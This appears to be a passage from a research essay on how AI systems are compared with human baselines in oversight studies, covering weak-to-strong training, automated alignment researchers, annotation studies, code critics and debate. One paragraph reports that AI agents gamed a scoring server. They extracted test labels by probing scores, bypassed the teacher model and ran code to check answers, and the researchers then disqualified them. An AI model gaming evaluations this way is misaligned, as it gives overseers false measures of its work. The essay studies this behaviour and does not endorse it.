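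Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, used weaker language models in place of human judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for different answers and the judge chooses between them. In the alternative, consultancy, a single strong model argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

When the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy on every task. They were also more accurate after debates than when they answered alone if the debaters could read a passage that the judges could not see. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where debaters and judges had the same information, the comparison with answering alone gave mixed results.

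Debate's lead over consultancy is the more reliable finding, because the same weak model judges both and some of its failings cancel out. Whether debate beats no help depends more on the judge. A small model may lose track of an argument that a person could follow, or know facts that the person doesn't. Only debates judged by people can show whether the mixed results come from debate itself or from using a model in place of a human judge.

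### Two researchers against nine AI agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used human baselines in two roles. They asked AI agents to find better ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak model "stands in for humans" as supervisors, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Two people also competed against the agents as researchers.

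The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting labels from the student itself, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

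The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and combine them. The agents also started with the researchers' code, and each received a different, loosely worded research direction. In a run without separate directions, the agents still scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the researchers' score, but people's suggestions probably account for a sizeable part of the final lead.

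The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring server, which returned their PGR on the test data. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If chance variation has a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 equally good submissions will score about 0.13 above its true PGR. That is far too little to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but agents could build on lucky results. In an extreme case, one agent trained many versions from different random starting points, kept the best and used it to train the next generation.

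Some agents cheated. An agent could work out the correct label for an example by changing only that prediction and checking whether the score rose. One agent ignored the teacher on mathematics and chose the most common answer to each problem, and agents ran the programs in coding tasks to see whether they worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

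Tests on other tasks are better evidence that the agents' methods work. The researchers applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding, changing only their settings. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse.

In a trial using Anthropic's production training system, Claude Sonnet 4's score on a held-out test rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method used in this trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, not 0.97. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also says the results "vanished in production", which slightly overstates one failed attempt with one method. The researchers suspect that they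 drew out the model's own preferences poorly, but the study offers no evidence that the agents' methods improve a production model.

### Twenty-eight researchers without a second try

A follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), had a larger human baseline. Agents devised training methods to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For seven of these faults, 28 human researchers also submitted a total of 30 ideas for methods. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea.

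The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people submitted written proposals and could not improve them after seeing results. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel, read the scores and tried again. Their result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods per fault, while the human result is the best of one to seven. At their average pace, the agents would have scored at least 20 methods in those 6.4 hours.

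The lack of a second try mattered more because any method that damaged the model's general abilities scored zero, however much safer it made the model. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed this check and scored above zero. Someone who had seen the failed check might have fixed the method with a small change, such as training more gently. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

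Another of their experiments suggests that repeated attempts mattered more than the quality of the first idea. They gave 30 agent runs a human idea to develop and let 30 others choose their own direction, and both groups ended with similar scores. If the human ideas had been much worse starting points, the first group would probably have scored lower. However, the agents could abandon the human idea after a fair try, which would have narrowed any difference.

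The size of the agents' lead also depends on how one combines the human results. For deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the safety gap and people closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of six human proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 70%.

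### Beating researchers and supervising models

Both studies show that AI agents can beat particular researchers at raising a measurable score. The PGR of 0.97 is weak evidence on the separate question of whether AI can supervise in place of people. The agents improved their methods because a server with the correct labels scored every attempt, and anyone supervising a model more capable than people would have no such server. For the chat task, many of the labels came from people who had rated answers for two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

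Anthropic hopes that methods discovered where correct labels exist will also work where they don't. The results on mathematics and coding give this some support. But the researchers had correct labels for those tasks too. The student had also probably read many human solutions to similar problems, which is one of the differences Burns and colleagues warned about.

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing AI supervision by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Within about 60 hours, the best dataset closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri, an automated safety audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

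The baseline here is a company's whole training process, which has many aims besides the ten faults in the audit, while Claude Sonnet 5 could work directly on raising the audit score. The two models are also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much weaker supervisor could do the same. Because AI models conduct and score the Petri audits, a fault that they and Claude Sonnet 5 all miss would not lower the score.

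## Labelling studies with crowd workers and small expert panels

In a simpler and very common kind of study, researchers have people and an existing AI model label the same texts, without training a model, and score both against reference labels. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) reported in *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) workers, at a thirtieth of the cost.

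Later studies drew their labels from other groups of people and combined them in other ways. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* compared GPT-4 with a complete crowdsourcing process. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) used students as coders. Wei and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested SAFE, an automated fact-checker, against labels that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had paid freelancers to produce for *FActScore*.

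| Study | People compared with the AI | Judgements per item | Payment | Who made the reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilardi and colleagues | MTurk workers with Amazon's "Master" status | 2 | About 9 cents per label | Trained political science students |
| *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* | MTurk workers who had passed a paid test | 20 with each of two interfaces | At least $10 an hour, by the researchers' estimate | One biomedical expert, a co-author |
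| Bermejo and colleagues | Students at a Spanish university | 2 | Course credit | The authors and a research assistant |
| Wei and colleagues (SAFE) | Freelancers from the website Upwork | 1 for most texts, 2 for a tenth of them | $15–25 an hour | The authors, for 100 disagreements |

All the AI models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Current models would probably score higher, but that wouldn't improve a weak human baseline.

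### Two crowd workers per text

Three political science students made the reference labels for Gilardi and colleagues. After training, they labelled tweets and news articles, for example by whether a tweet was about content moderation, which of six topics it covered, or whether it supported repealing Section 230, a US law central to content moderation. The crowd workers and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) received the same written instructions, but the paper describes no training for the workers.

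The researchers measured accuracy only on texts where both students had chosen the same label. The students agreed 79% of the time on average, so this rule excluded roughly a fifth of the labels, probably including many of the hard cases. Even then, ChatGPT's accuracy at judging relevance, a choice between two labels, ranged from 59% to 83% across the four sets of texts.

Two workers are too few for a majority vote, so the 25-point lead is over the average individual worker. Pairs of workers agreed only 56% of the time, which suggests that many workers were careless or needed training. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* cites earlier research that found Amazon's Master status ineffective as a filter. It also criticises studies of this kind for not removing poor workers as the job goes on, even though removing them is normal practice when researchers build a dataset.

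Two runs of ChatGPT also gave the same label 91% of the time at the default setting and 97% at a less random one. These figures are far higher than the agreement rates between people, but they come from comparing one model with itself, not different labellers. Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the labels are correct, since a model that gave every tweet the same label would agree with itself 100% of the time.

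ChatGPT's lead tended to be larger on tasks where the students agreed less, and Gilardi and colleagues suggest that it may do especially well on complex work. However, the comparison left out the hardest tasks. In an appendix, they report that they tried unsuccessfully to have people label the news articles by stance, topic and policy frame, so those tasks had no reference labels.

*Open-source LLMs for text annotation* later extended the comparison to 9,777 texts and more models. It treats the question of whether to use crowd workers or research assistants as having "already been answered" by the first study's finding that GPT-3.5 outperforms the crowd. But that evidence covers only individual workers who passed a weak filter, and nobody combined their answers.

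### Twenty workers and a way to weight them

*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* did much more to get accurate labels from its crowd workers. The task was to sort sentence segments from 200 biomedical abstracts into background, purpose, method, finding or other. To qualify, workers watched a tutorial video and labelled a practice abstract. The researchers released the abstracts in four batches, inspected the weakest workers' labels after each batch, and barred people who kept making mistakes. They used only papers from 2022 or later because GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen them in training.

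| Source of labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd, simple majority vote | 44.2% or 47.7%, depending on the interface |
| Crowd, best method of cleaning and combining | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| Second expert | 85.9% |
| Crowd and GPT-4 combined, best method | 87.5% |

The majority vote did badly because most workers were right only 20% to 30% of the time, and guessing among five labels would score 20%. The best crowd result came from excluding everyone the researchers had barred and giving more weight to workers who seemed reliable. The method, one-coin Dawid–Skene, starts with provisional labels and estimates each worker's accuracy from how often they match. It then recalculates the labels with more weight on accurate workers, and repeats both steps until little changes. With $K$ categories, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, a worker with accuracy $p$ gets this weight:

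$$w = \log\frac{p\,(K-1)}{1-p}$$

With five categories, a worker who is right 80% of the time gets a vote with a weight of 2.77, while one who is right 25% of the time, which is close to guessing, gets a weight of 0.29. One accurate worker can therefore outvote nine of these weaker workers who all pick the same wrong label. In a simple majority vote, two weaker workers would be enough to outvote the accurate one.

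GPT-4 reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the best crowd result, but accuracy was highest when GPT-4's label was added to the crowd's as if it came from one more worker. The crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at the other categories, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. A team that compared only the separate scores might drop the crowd and lose that improvement.

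The size of GPT-4's lead depends almost entirely on how the researchers processed the human labels. With the interface that produced the best result, crowd accuracy ranged from 43% to 81.5%, depending on the processing method. The most accurate method reached 51.7% when the researchers kept the barred workers' labels. If the researchers had used only a majority vote, they would have reported that GPT-4 led by more than 35 points.

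However, the 81.5% somewhat overstates the crowd's performance. The researchers tried two interfaces, three ways of cleaning the labels and eight ways of combining them, then picked the best of the 48 combinations by scoring them all against the reference labels, which a team labelling new data could not do. The 87.5% has the same problem, because only two of the eight combining methods did better than GPT-4 on its own, and only with one of the interfaces.

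One pathologist, who had helped to create the labelling scheme, assigned the reference labels. The second expert, a doctoral student in informatics, disagreed with 14% of them. The first author also reviewed samples of 200 errors and judged the text ambiguous in 41% of GPT-4's errors and 32.5% of the best crowd method's. Ambiguous text therefore accounts for about seven percentage points of GPT-4's error rate and six of the crowd's. Another expert might have labelled enough of these cases differently to remove the two-point gap between the two error rates.

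The difference in cost is much clearer. The crowd labels cost $4,508, including the qualification test, and took weeks of work on interfaces and quality checks. GPT-4 cost $122 and took two days. The study supports using GPT-4 as a cheaper substitute of similar quality, at least on this task. It doesn't show that GPT-4 labels better than trained people, since both experts could still find errors in its work and the second expert scored higher.

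### Students reading Spanish news

Bermejo and colleagues argue that their students were a stronger baseline than typical crowd workers. The 146 students read articles from 2011 to 2013 about a programme to pay Spanish towns' overdue bills. They listed and counted the towns in each article, then said whether it criticised the municipal government, who made the criticism and whom it targeted. Four AI models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all scored higher than the students on every task, although GPT-3.5's lead was not always statistically significant.

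The students knew Spanish politics better than most crowd workers would, but had little reason to work hard because they earned credit for finishing and for passing two attention checks, not for correct answers. The median student spent just under six minutes on each article and its five questions. Two students who read the same article agreed only 58% of the time on whether it criticised the municipal government, and 37% of the time on who made the criticism.

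Some questions also required knowing a politician's party. The students were 19 on average, so they had been small children when the articles appeared, and they got no reward for looking up the answer. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* suggests that non-experts may do better when the wording reveals the answer than when they have to infer it. The questions about criticism often required inference.

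The newer models still came out ahead when the researchers repeated the comparison with only the better-scoring half of the students, so carelessness does not explain the whole result. The researchers had chosen this half by its scores on the same articles, so some of these students were probably lucky, which makes the models' lead more convincing. But the scores are for students working alone, and the study had only two students per article, too few to test a panel.

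To make the reference labels, one author answered all the questions, and then a second author or a research assistant answered them while able to see the first set of answers. The authors discussed any disagreements. The second reader matched the first on 82% to 91% of articles, depending on the task. On the three tasks where everyone had the same instructions, the best models matched the final labels at least 70% of the time, and the students did so less than 70% of the time. The models still agreed with the experts somewhat less often than the experts agreed with each other.

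### SAFE and the word "superhuman"

SAFE uses a language model to split a long answer into single facts, search Google for each one and decide whether the results support it. Wei and colleagues compared its verdicts with freelancers' labels on about 16,000 facts from AI-written biographies. VentureBeat reported that the two agreed on 72% of facts and that SAFE was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. The researchers settled these disagreements themselves, with access to the whole internet, and wrote that AI agents can achieve "superhuman rating performance".

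The freelancers were right in at most the other 24 cases. If the researchers' verdicts are correct, SAFE was therefore more accurate by about $0.28 \times (0.76 - 0.24)$, or 15 percentage points. The small sample leaves a range of roughly 10 to 19 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. Min and colleagues paid $15–25 an hour, which is better than this suggests, but they spent only $4 on each biography, which contained about 34 facts on average. At those rates, $4 would pay for 17 to 28 seconds per fact, even if all of it went on checking. Most facts also had only one checker.

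A bigger problem is that the freelancers had to say whether English Wikipedia supported a fact, while SAFE and the researchers could use the rest of the web. If a fact was true but missing from Wikipedia, a freelancer who followed the instructions would mark it "not supported". SAFE might find it elsewhere, and the researchers would then count the freelancer's answer as an error. The more disagreements of this kind there were, the less the result measures the freelancers' skill. A fairer test would let the freelancers use Google or restrict SAFE to Wikipedia.

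The freelancers seem to have done reasonably well, judged by the instructions they were given. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 facts that the freelancers had marked as unsupported and found three mistakes, typically because the supporting information was on a Wikipedia page other than the subject's own. The review can't give an overall error rate because it covered so few facts and only one kind of label.

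Checking only disagreements also misses any facts that SAFE and the freelancers both got wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a similar procedure, in which experts re-judged only the items where an AI model's answer differed from the original label. This can only raise the model's score, because the experts can overturn its apparent errors but never check its apparent successes. Re-judging a random sample of the agreements as well would fix this.

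It is also unclear how far the result applies beyond biographies, which are full of short, checkable facts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that the SAFE evaluation used only biographies. They found that SAFE also runs checks on statements that nobody could verify, such as "I am 1000% better". SAFE can make errors that a person would easily avoid. In one case from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), repetitive search results led it to conclude that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

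The claim that SAFE is about 20 times cheaper is better supported. A twentieth of $4 is 20 cents per biography, which even a much cheaper crowd would struggle to match. Wei and colleagues showed that SAFE can replace quick checks by individual freelancers at a far lower price. Showing that SAFE is "superhuman" would require comparing it with professional fact-checkers who had enough time and the same sources.

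### What experts cost and how often they are wrong

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators judge each claim in AI answers about misleading information from Japanese social media. All three saw the same web pages, up to ten from approved sources. This cost $7.50 per claim, about 60 times as much per fact as the freelancers' work.

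If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and the other two found nothing, the researchers kept the first annotator's label. This suits fact-checking, because the other two may have missed the evidence. The researchers used a majority vote only when annotators had found conflicting evidence. Two more people then relabelled 50 claims using the passages that the original annotators had chosen, and all the labels matched on 94% of the claims. This is good evidence that the original annotators read the passages correctly, but weaker evidence that they found the right ones.

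Specialists can do badly when the work is long and difficult. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level researchers checked claims in AI-written reports on questions they had proposed from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and full pay depended on passing them. Without AI help, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden tests right. Four in five of these tests contained a planted error, so the specialists misjudged at least 24% of the planted errors.

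They did much better at reviewing other verdicts, reaching 90.9% accuracy after four rounds of weighing evidence from increasingly capable AI agents. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the claims again rather than from the AI. Still, a baseline of "PhD experts" can vary widely. An AI model with 75% accuracy would score 14 points above these specialists in one comparison and 16 points below them in the other.

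### Individual scores and consensus scores

Small panels often discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus, which becomes the reference label. These discussions take time. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), three people spent about 58 hours judging the work of AI coding agents and another 28.5 hours reaching a consensus. Many projects lack the resources to have several people review each item at all. In the benchmark ImpactBench (October 2026), only four metrics had several reviewers per item, so agreement between reviewers cannot be calculated for the rest.

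Comparing an AI model and individual panel members with the panel's own consensus can put the AI at a disadvantage, because each person helped to decide the answer. Suppose three people are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their errors are independent, and the majority view is the reference label. A panel member differs from the majority only when the other two agree with each other and not with that member, which happens with this probability:

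$$p^2(1-p) + (1-p)^2p = p(1-p) = 0.16$$

Each panel member, with 80% accuracy, matches the reference 84% of the time, while an outsider with the same accuracy matches it only 74%. To reach 84%, an AI would have to be right 93% of the time. The alternative annotator test avoids this problem by leaving the person being scored out of the reference.

Scoring experts against their own consensus favours the humans and makes AI look worse than it is. The other biases in this section have the opposite effect. For example, giving crowd workers only seconds per item makes AI look better than it is. To tell which has happened, readers need to know whether the people being scored helped make the reference labels, as well as how many people there were and what qualifications they had.

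### Predicting what a group thinks

On matters of opinion, researchers often use a large group's average view as the reference. AI has some of its strongest recent results in these comparisons. In the toxicity study by Amin and colleagues (April 2026), the model predicted the group's view better than one member's own opinion did, and one model estimate was worth the judgements of three to five women.

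A model can meet this standard even if its estimates are fairly inaccurate. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic and each woman answers yes or no. One woman's answer puts the share at either 100% or 0%, so it is off by at least 40 points. The earlier formula for averaging human labels gives a typical error of 49 points for one woman, 24 points for four and 7 points for fifty. A model whose estimates are typically off by 24 points would therefore be as accurate as four women's averaged answers on comments like this one.

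The model has an advantage only when the target is the group's average, the human sample is small, and the model's error for that group is smaller than the sampling error of the people it replaces. The last condition failed when Occhipinti and colleagues told models to answer as a member of a group. To check this condition, researchers have to ask many people in the group about at least a sample of the items.

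Even when a model predicts the average perfectly, its output is a forecast of women's views rather than a preference. A woman who does not find the comment toxic is reporting her own view, which is part of that average, yet this scoring method treats her answer as an error of 60 points. If a developer turns the 60% forecast into a single "toxic" label, the data no longer show that 40% of women did not find the comment toxic.

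Forecasts can also go out of date. If people's views of a phrase change next year, a model trained on older text may keep predicting the old average, and a developer who has stopped asking people won't be able to tell. AI estimates are well suited to questions such as roughly how many users would object to a new policy, but less suitable as training labels for an assistant that is supposed to learn what particular people want.

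### AI in the human labels

Some labels in a human baseline may come from AI without the researchers' knowledge. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky et al., 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model on a task that involved summarising abstracts. Workers have less reason to use one when they can label an item with a single click. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* acknowledges that its workers could have used chatbots, but copying the text into one would have taken longer than choosing a label. Most of the workers were also right only 20% to 30% of the time, so few of them can have been copying answers from a good model.

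The effect of hidden AI use depends on what the labels are for. If the study compares the workers' accuracy with the AI's, copying hides the difference by moving their accuracy towards the AI's. If the workers' labels are the reference for scoring the AI, copying raises the AI's score. Suppose a model would agree with 71% of genuine human labels, as in the earlier example, but 30% of the reference labels are copies of its own answers. Its measured agreement is then $0.7 \times 71\% + 30\%$, or about 80%, though the model is no better.

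Openly giving annotators AI suggestions can have a similar effect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 350 annotators on subjective tasks with more than one reasonable answer. Annotators often adopted the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels. AI models then scored higher when evaluated against these labels.

The specialists in *DeepFact* also saw AI verdicts before giving their final answers, but the hidden tests showed that their accuracy had improved. Subjective tasks have no known answers to check against, so closer agreement with the AI could mean better labels or more copying. To tell the difference, researchers need some labels from people who haven't seen the AI's suggestions, and they should score the AI against those labels.

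## Experiments with people as supervisors, alone and with AI help

Supervising a capable AI system is often harder than labelling a tweet, because it means finding faults in work that looks right, such as a security hole in a program that runs. Even experienced reviewers miss many of these faults. AI models can look for them or help people find them. To show that AI should replace human supervisors, researchers therefore have to compare it with people who have AI help as well as people who don't.

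### Three arms

A full test compares people alone, AI alone, and people with AI help. Suppose 100 programs each contain one serious bug. People alone find 40, the AI finds 60, and people who can read the AI's comments find 70. A study without the third group would show AI clearly ahead of people, and a developer who then stopped using human reviewers would miss ten bugs that reviewers with AI help would have found.

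If a study leaves out the AI-alone arm, readers can't tell whether the people contributed anything. Suppose AI help raised people's score from 40 to 70. If the AI alone also scored 70, there would be little reason to keep the people. Without the people-alone arm, readers can't tell how much the team depends on the AI, which matters if the AI has the same blind spots as the system it reviews.

Each arm also needs a count of false alarms, because a reviewer who flags every line of a program catches every bug but produces a useless review.

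### Critiques of summaries

At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested two of the three arms in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Labellers read a summary of one aspect of a passage and wrote as many criticisms of the summary as they could. The summaries came from an AI model, from people writing honestly, or from people who had deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw. In the assisted arm, labellers also saw up to eight critiques from the same model, which they could adopt with a click and edit.

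Labellers found the planted flaws 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. They took only slightly longer with help, and their criticisms were about as good. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

The 27% may understate what people can do, because labellers were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. A reader who skims can't tell what a summary has left out, and omissions were the most common fault the model pointed out. However, labellers had no time limit and were told to put in enough effort to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time.

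The experiment had no AI-alone arm, so it can't show how much the people added. If help worked only by pointing out flaws that labellers would have missed, the model's critiques must have covered at least 18% of the planted flaws. They could have covered more than 45% if labellers rejected some correct critiques. In a separate test, labellers found the model's critiques helpful much less often than human ones, which suggests that people were still worth including. However, that test used only summaries in which people had already found a flaw, so it left out any flaws the model might have found in summaries that people had wrongly passed.

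### CriticGPT and the contractors

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) included all three arms. It tested CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained with RLHF to comment on errors in ChatGPT's code. The human reviewers were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code and consult reference manuals, so they had far more time and resources than reviewers in most labelling studies.

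For one set of bugs, contractors inserted subtle errors into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule. For the other set, the researchers took code that a rater had already marked down for a clear fault.

Contractors compared four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, and none rated their own work. They saw a description of the known bug and rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught that bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall.

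CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. It had trained on bugs of this kind, but ordinary ChatGPT also beat the contractors without that training. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. The choice of bugs favored people, which makes these results more convincing. Contractors had tried to get the inserted bugs past an AI, and a person had already caught every naturally occurring bug.

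For the third arm, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The resulting critiques covered far more than those people wrote alone, but no more than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than people's unaided critiques. The contractors therefore improved CriticGPT's critiques mainly by removing false or trivial comments.

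A developer could also reduce false alarms by making CriticGPT write shorter critiques, but it would then miss more bugs. McAleese and colleagues tested several lengths, and people working with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off between finding bugs and avoiding false alarms than CriticGPT alone did at any of them. If the researchers had counted only the bugs found, they would have missed this advantage and concluded that the people added nothing.

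The researchers give three main reasons, in order of importance, why contractors did worse than the models. The contractors made fewer comments, they lacked knowledge of particular software libraries, and some bugs were hard to find. If each comment had an independent 30% chance of catching the bug, four comments, CriticGPT's average, would catch it 76% of the time. Paying contractors for each confirmed bug or hiring people who knew the libraries might have narrowed the gap.

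McAleese and colleagues say it is "surely possible" to find people who could outperform the models of the time, but they chose contractors who represented OpenAI's workforce. That is the right baseline for deciding whether to give that workforce AI help, though it provides less evidence about how the best code reviewers would do.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated flawless, most of which were not code. Contractors who reviewed the answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, with the critique in view, gave 24% of them a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The gap probably overstates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

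### Debates with human judges

AI can also help a supervisor by arguing, either in a debate between two copies of a model or in consultancy, where one model defends an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Some researchers use weaker models as judges, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), but the experiments below also recruited people.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories that they were not allowed to read. The debaters had the full story and could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Across the project, the judges spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements, an average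 of at least nine minutes each.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people on Prolific, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, taking about 11 minutes per claim. The AI debaters could cite reference sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and collected 507 judgements, also on Prolific. Their participants chose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology.

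| Study | People without help | People after consultancy | People after debate | AI judges after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% | 60% | 70% | 70%, or 79% when playing people with particular backgrounds |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% | 49% | 58% | 79–96% for five commercial models |

People did better after debate than after consultancy in all three studies, but the evidence is weakest in the newest, Carro's. People in its consultancy condition started at 51% accuracy, not 41%, so they ended slightly worse than they began. Judges who saw a debate improved by a statistically significant amount. But with only 92 people in one condition and 80 in the other, the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points.

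Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls it "an especially weak protocol" and argues that earlier debate experiments were wrong to use it for comparison. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it can make judges rely too heavily on the AI. In Rahman's study, when a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time. Consultancy is useful for testing how people cope with a dishonest adviser, but beating it doesn't show that debate is better than an honest assistant or a search engine.

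### What the judges were not allowed to know

Human judges beat the AI judge by 12 points in Khan's study, while AI judges beat people by more than 20 points in Carro's. The results probably differ mainly because of the judges' access to information. Neither the people nor the AI judge in Khan's study could read the story. Carro and colleagues told people not to use the internet, chatbots or books, but could not stop the AI models from using what they had learned in training. The five commercial models were right 85–93% of the time even without a debate, which the researchers attribute to facts in the models' training data.

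One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or abandoned research into them as unworkable. Someone allowed to read about Concorde could probably settle this in minutes. The ban on looking things up suits the researchers' aim of studying people who lack the relevant knowledge. But it makes the study a poor test of whether AI judges should replace human ones, and the 41% starting score is weak evidence about human ability.

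The second half of the paper's title is also too strong. After debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%. Models that start with high scores have little room to improve, and the paper calls the results for AI judges mixed.

Khan's study has a different limitation, because its questions were easy for anyone who had the story. The researchers used only questions that every reader in an earlier study had answered correctly without a time limit. They also required that fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds with the text had answered correctly. Choosing questions this way exaggerates the effect of time, but it guarantees that every question was within human ability.

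For comparison, Khan and colleagues cite the earlier study's score of 89% for people who could read the text. Using that score, debate closed 97% of the gap between judges with no help and readers. But the 89% comes from a wider set of questions, and the researchers expect readers to score higher on the narrower set used in the debate study. If readers scored 100% on that set, debate would have closed only 70% of the gap.

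Withholding a text from a competent reader imitates only one feature of supervising a more capable AI, which is that the supervisor knows less. The judge in Khan's study understood every quotation, and a program guaranteed that the verified ones were real. A judge of an argument in advanced mathematics might have the whole proof and still be unable to follow it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may be ahead in reasoning as well as information, and they say their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence.

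### Ability and working conditions

The clearest way to separate people's ability from their working conditions would be to give a randomly chosen group more time, better tools or expert training and keep everything else the same. These debate studies did not do that, but they contain some indirect evidence.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes each check by a human supervisor with two error rates: how often the check would let a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. More time, training or a second reviewer can reduce mistakes in carrying out a check, but they can't help if the check itself is too weak to expose the false claim.

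Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind every wrong judgement and recorded the causes, sometimes more than one per case. In 67% of the wrong debate judgements, the AI debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. The AI debaters' mistakes therefore contributed to more wrong judgements than the human judges' mistakes did, at least on questions this easy to understand.

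Khan and colleagues also pooled up to six people's answers, giving more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy after debate from 88% to as much as 98%. A majority vote over three runs of the AI judge added about four points, and further runs added nothing. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because different people make more varied mistakes than repeated runs of one model. Most of these studies still report the accuracy of individual judges as their main human result.

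Carro and colleagues got a similar result by grouping people who had seen the same debate. Groups of three reached 65% accuracy with confidence-weighted votes, compared with 58% for single judges, although the groups also included people from other conditions. Discussion was less useful, as people who talked the question over in a chat room were right 63% of the time beforehand and 62% afterward.

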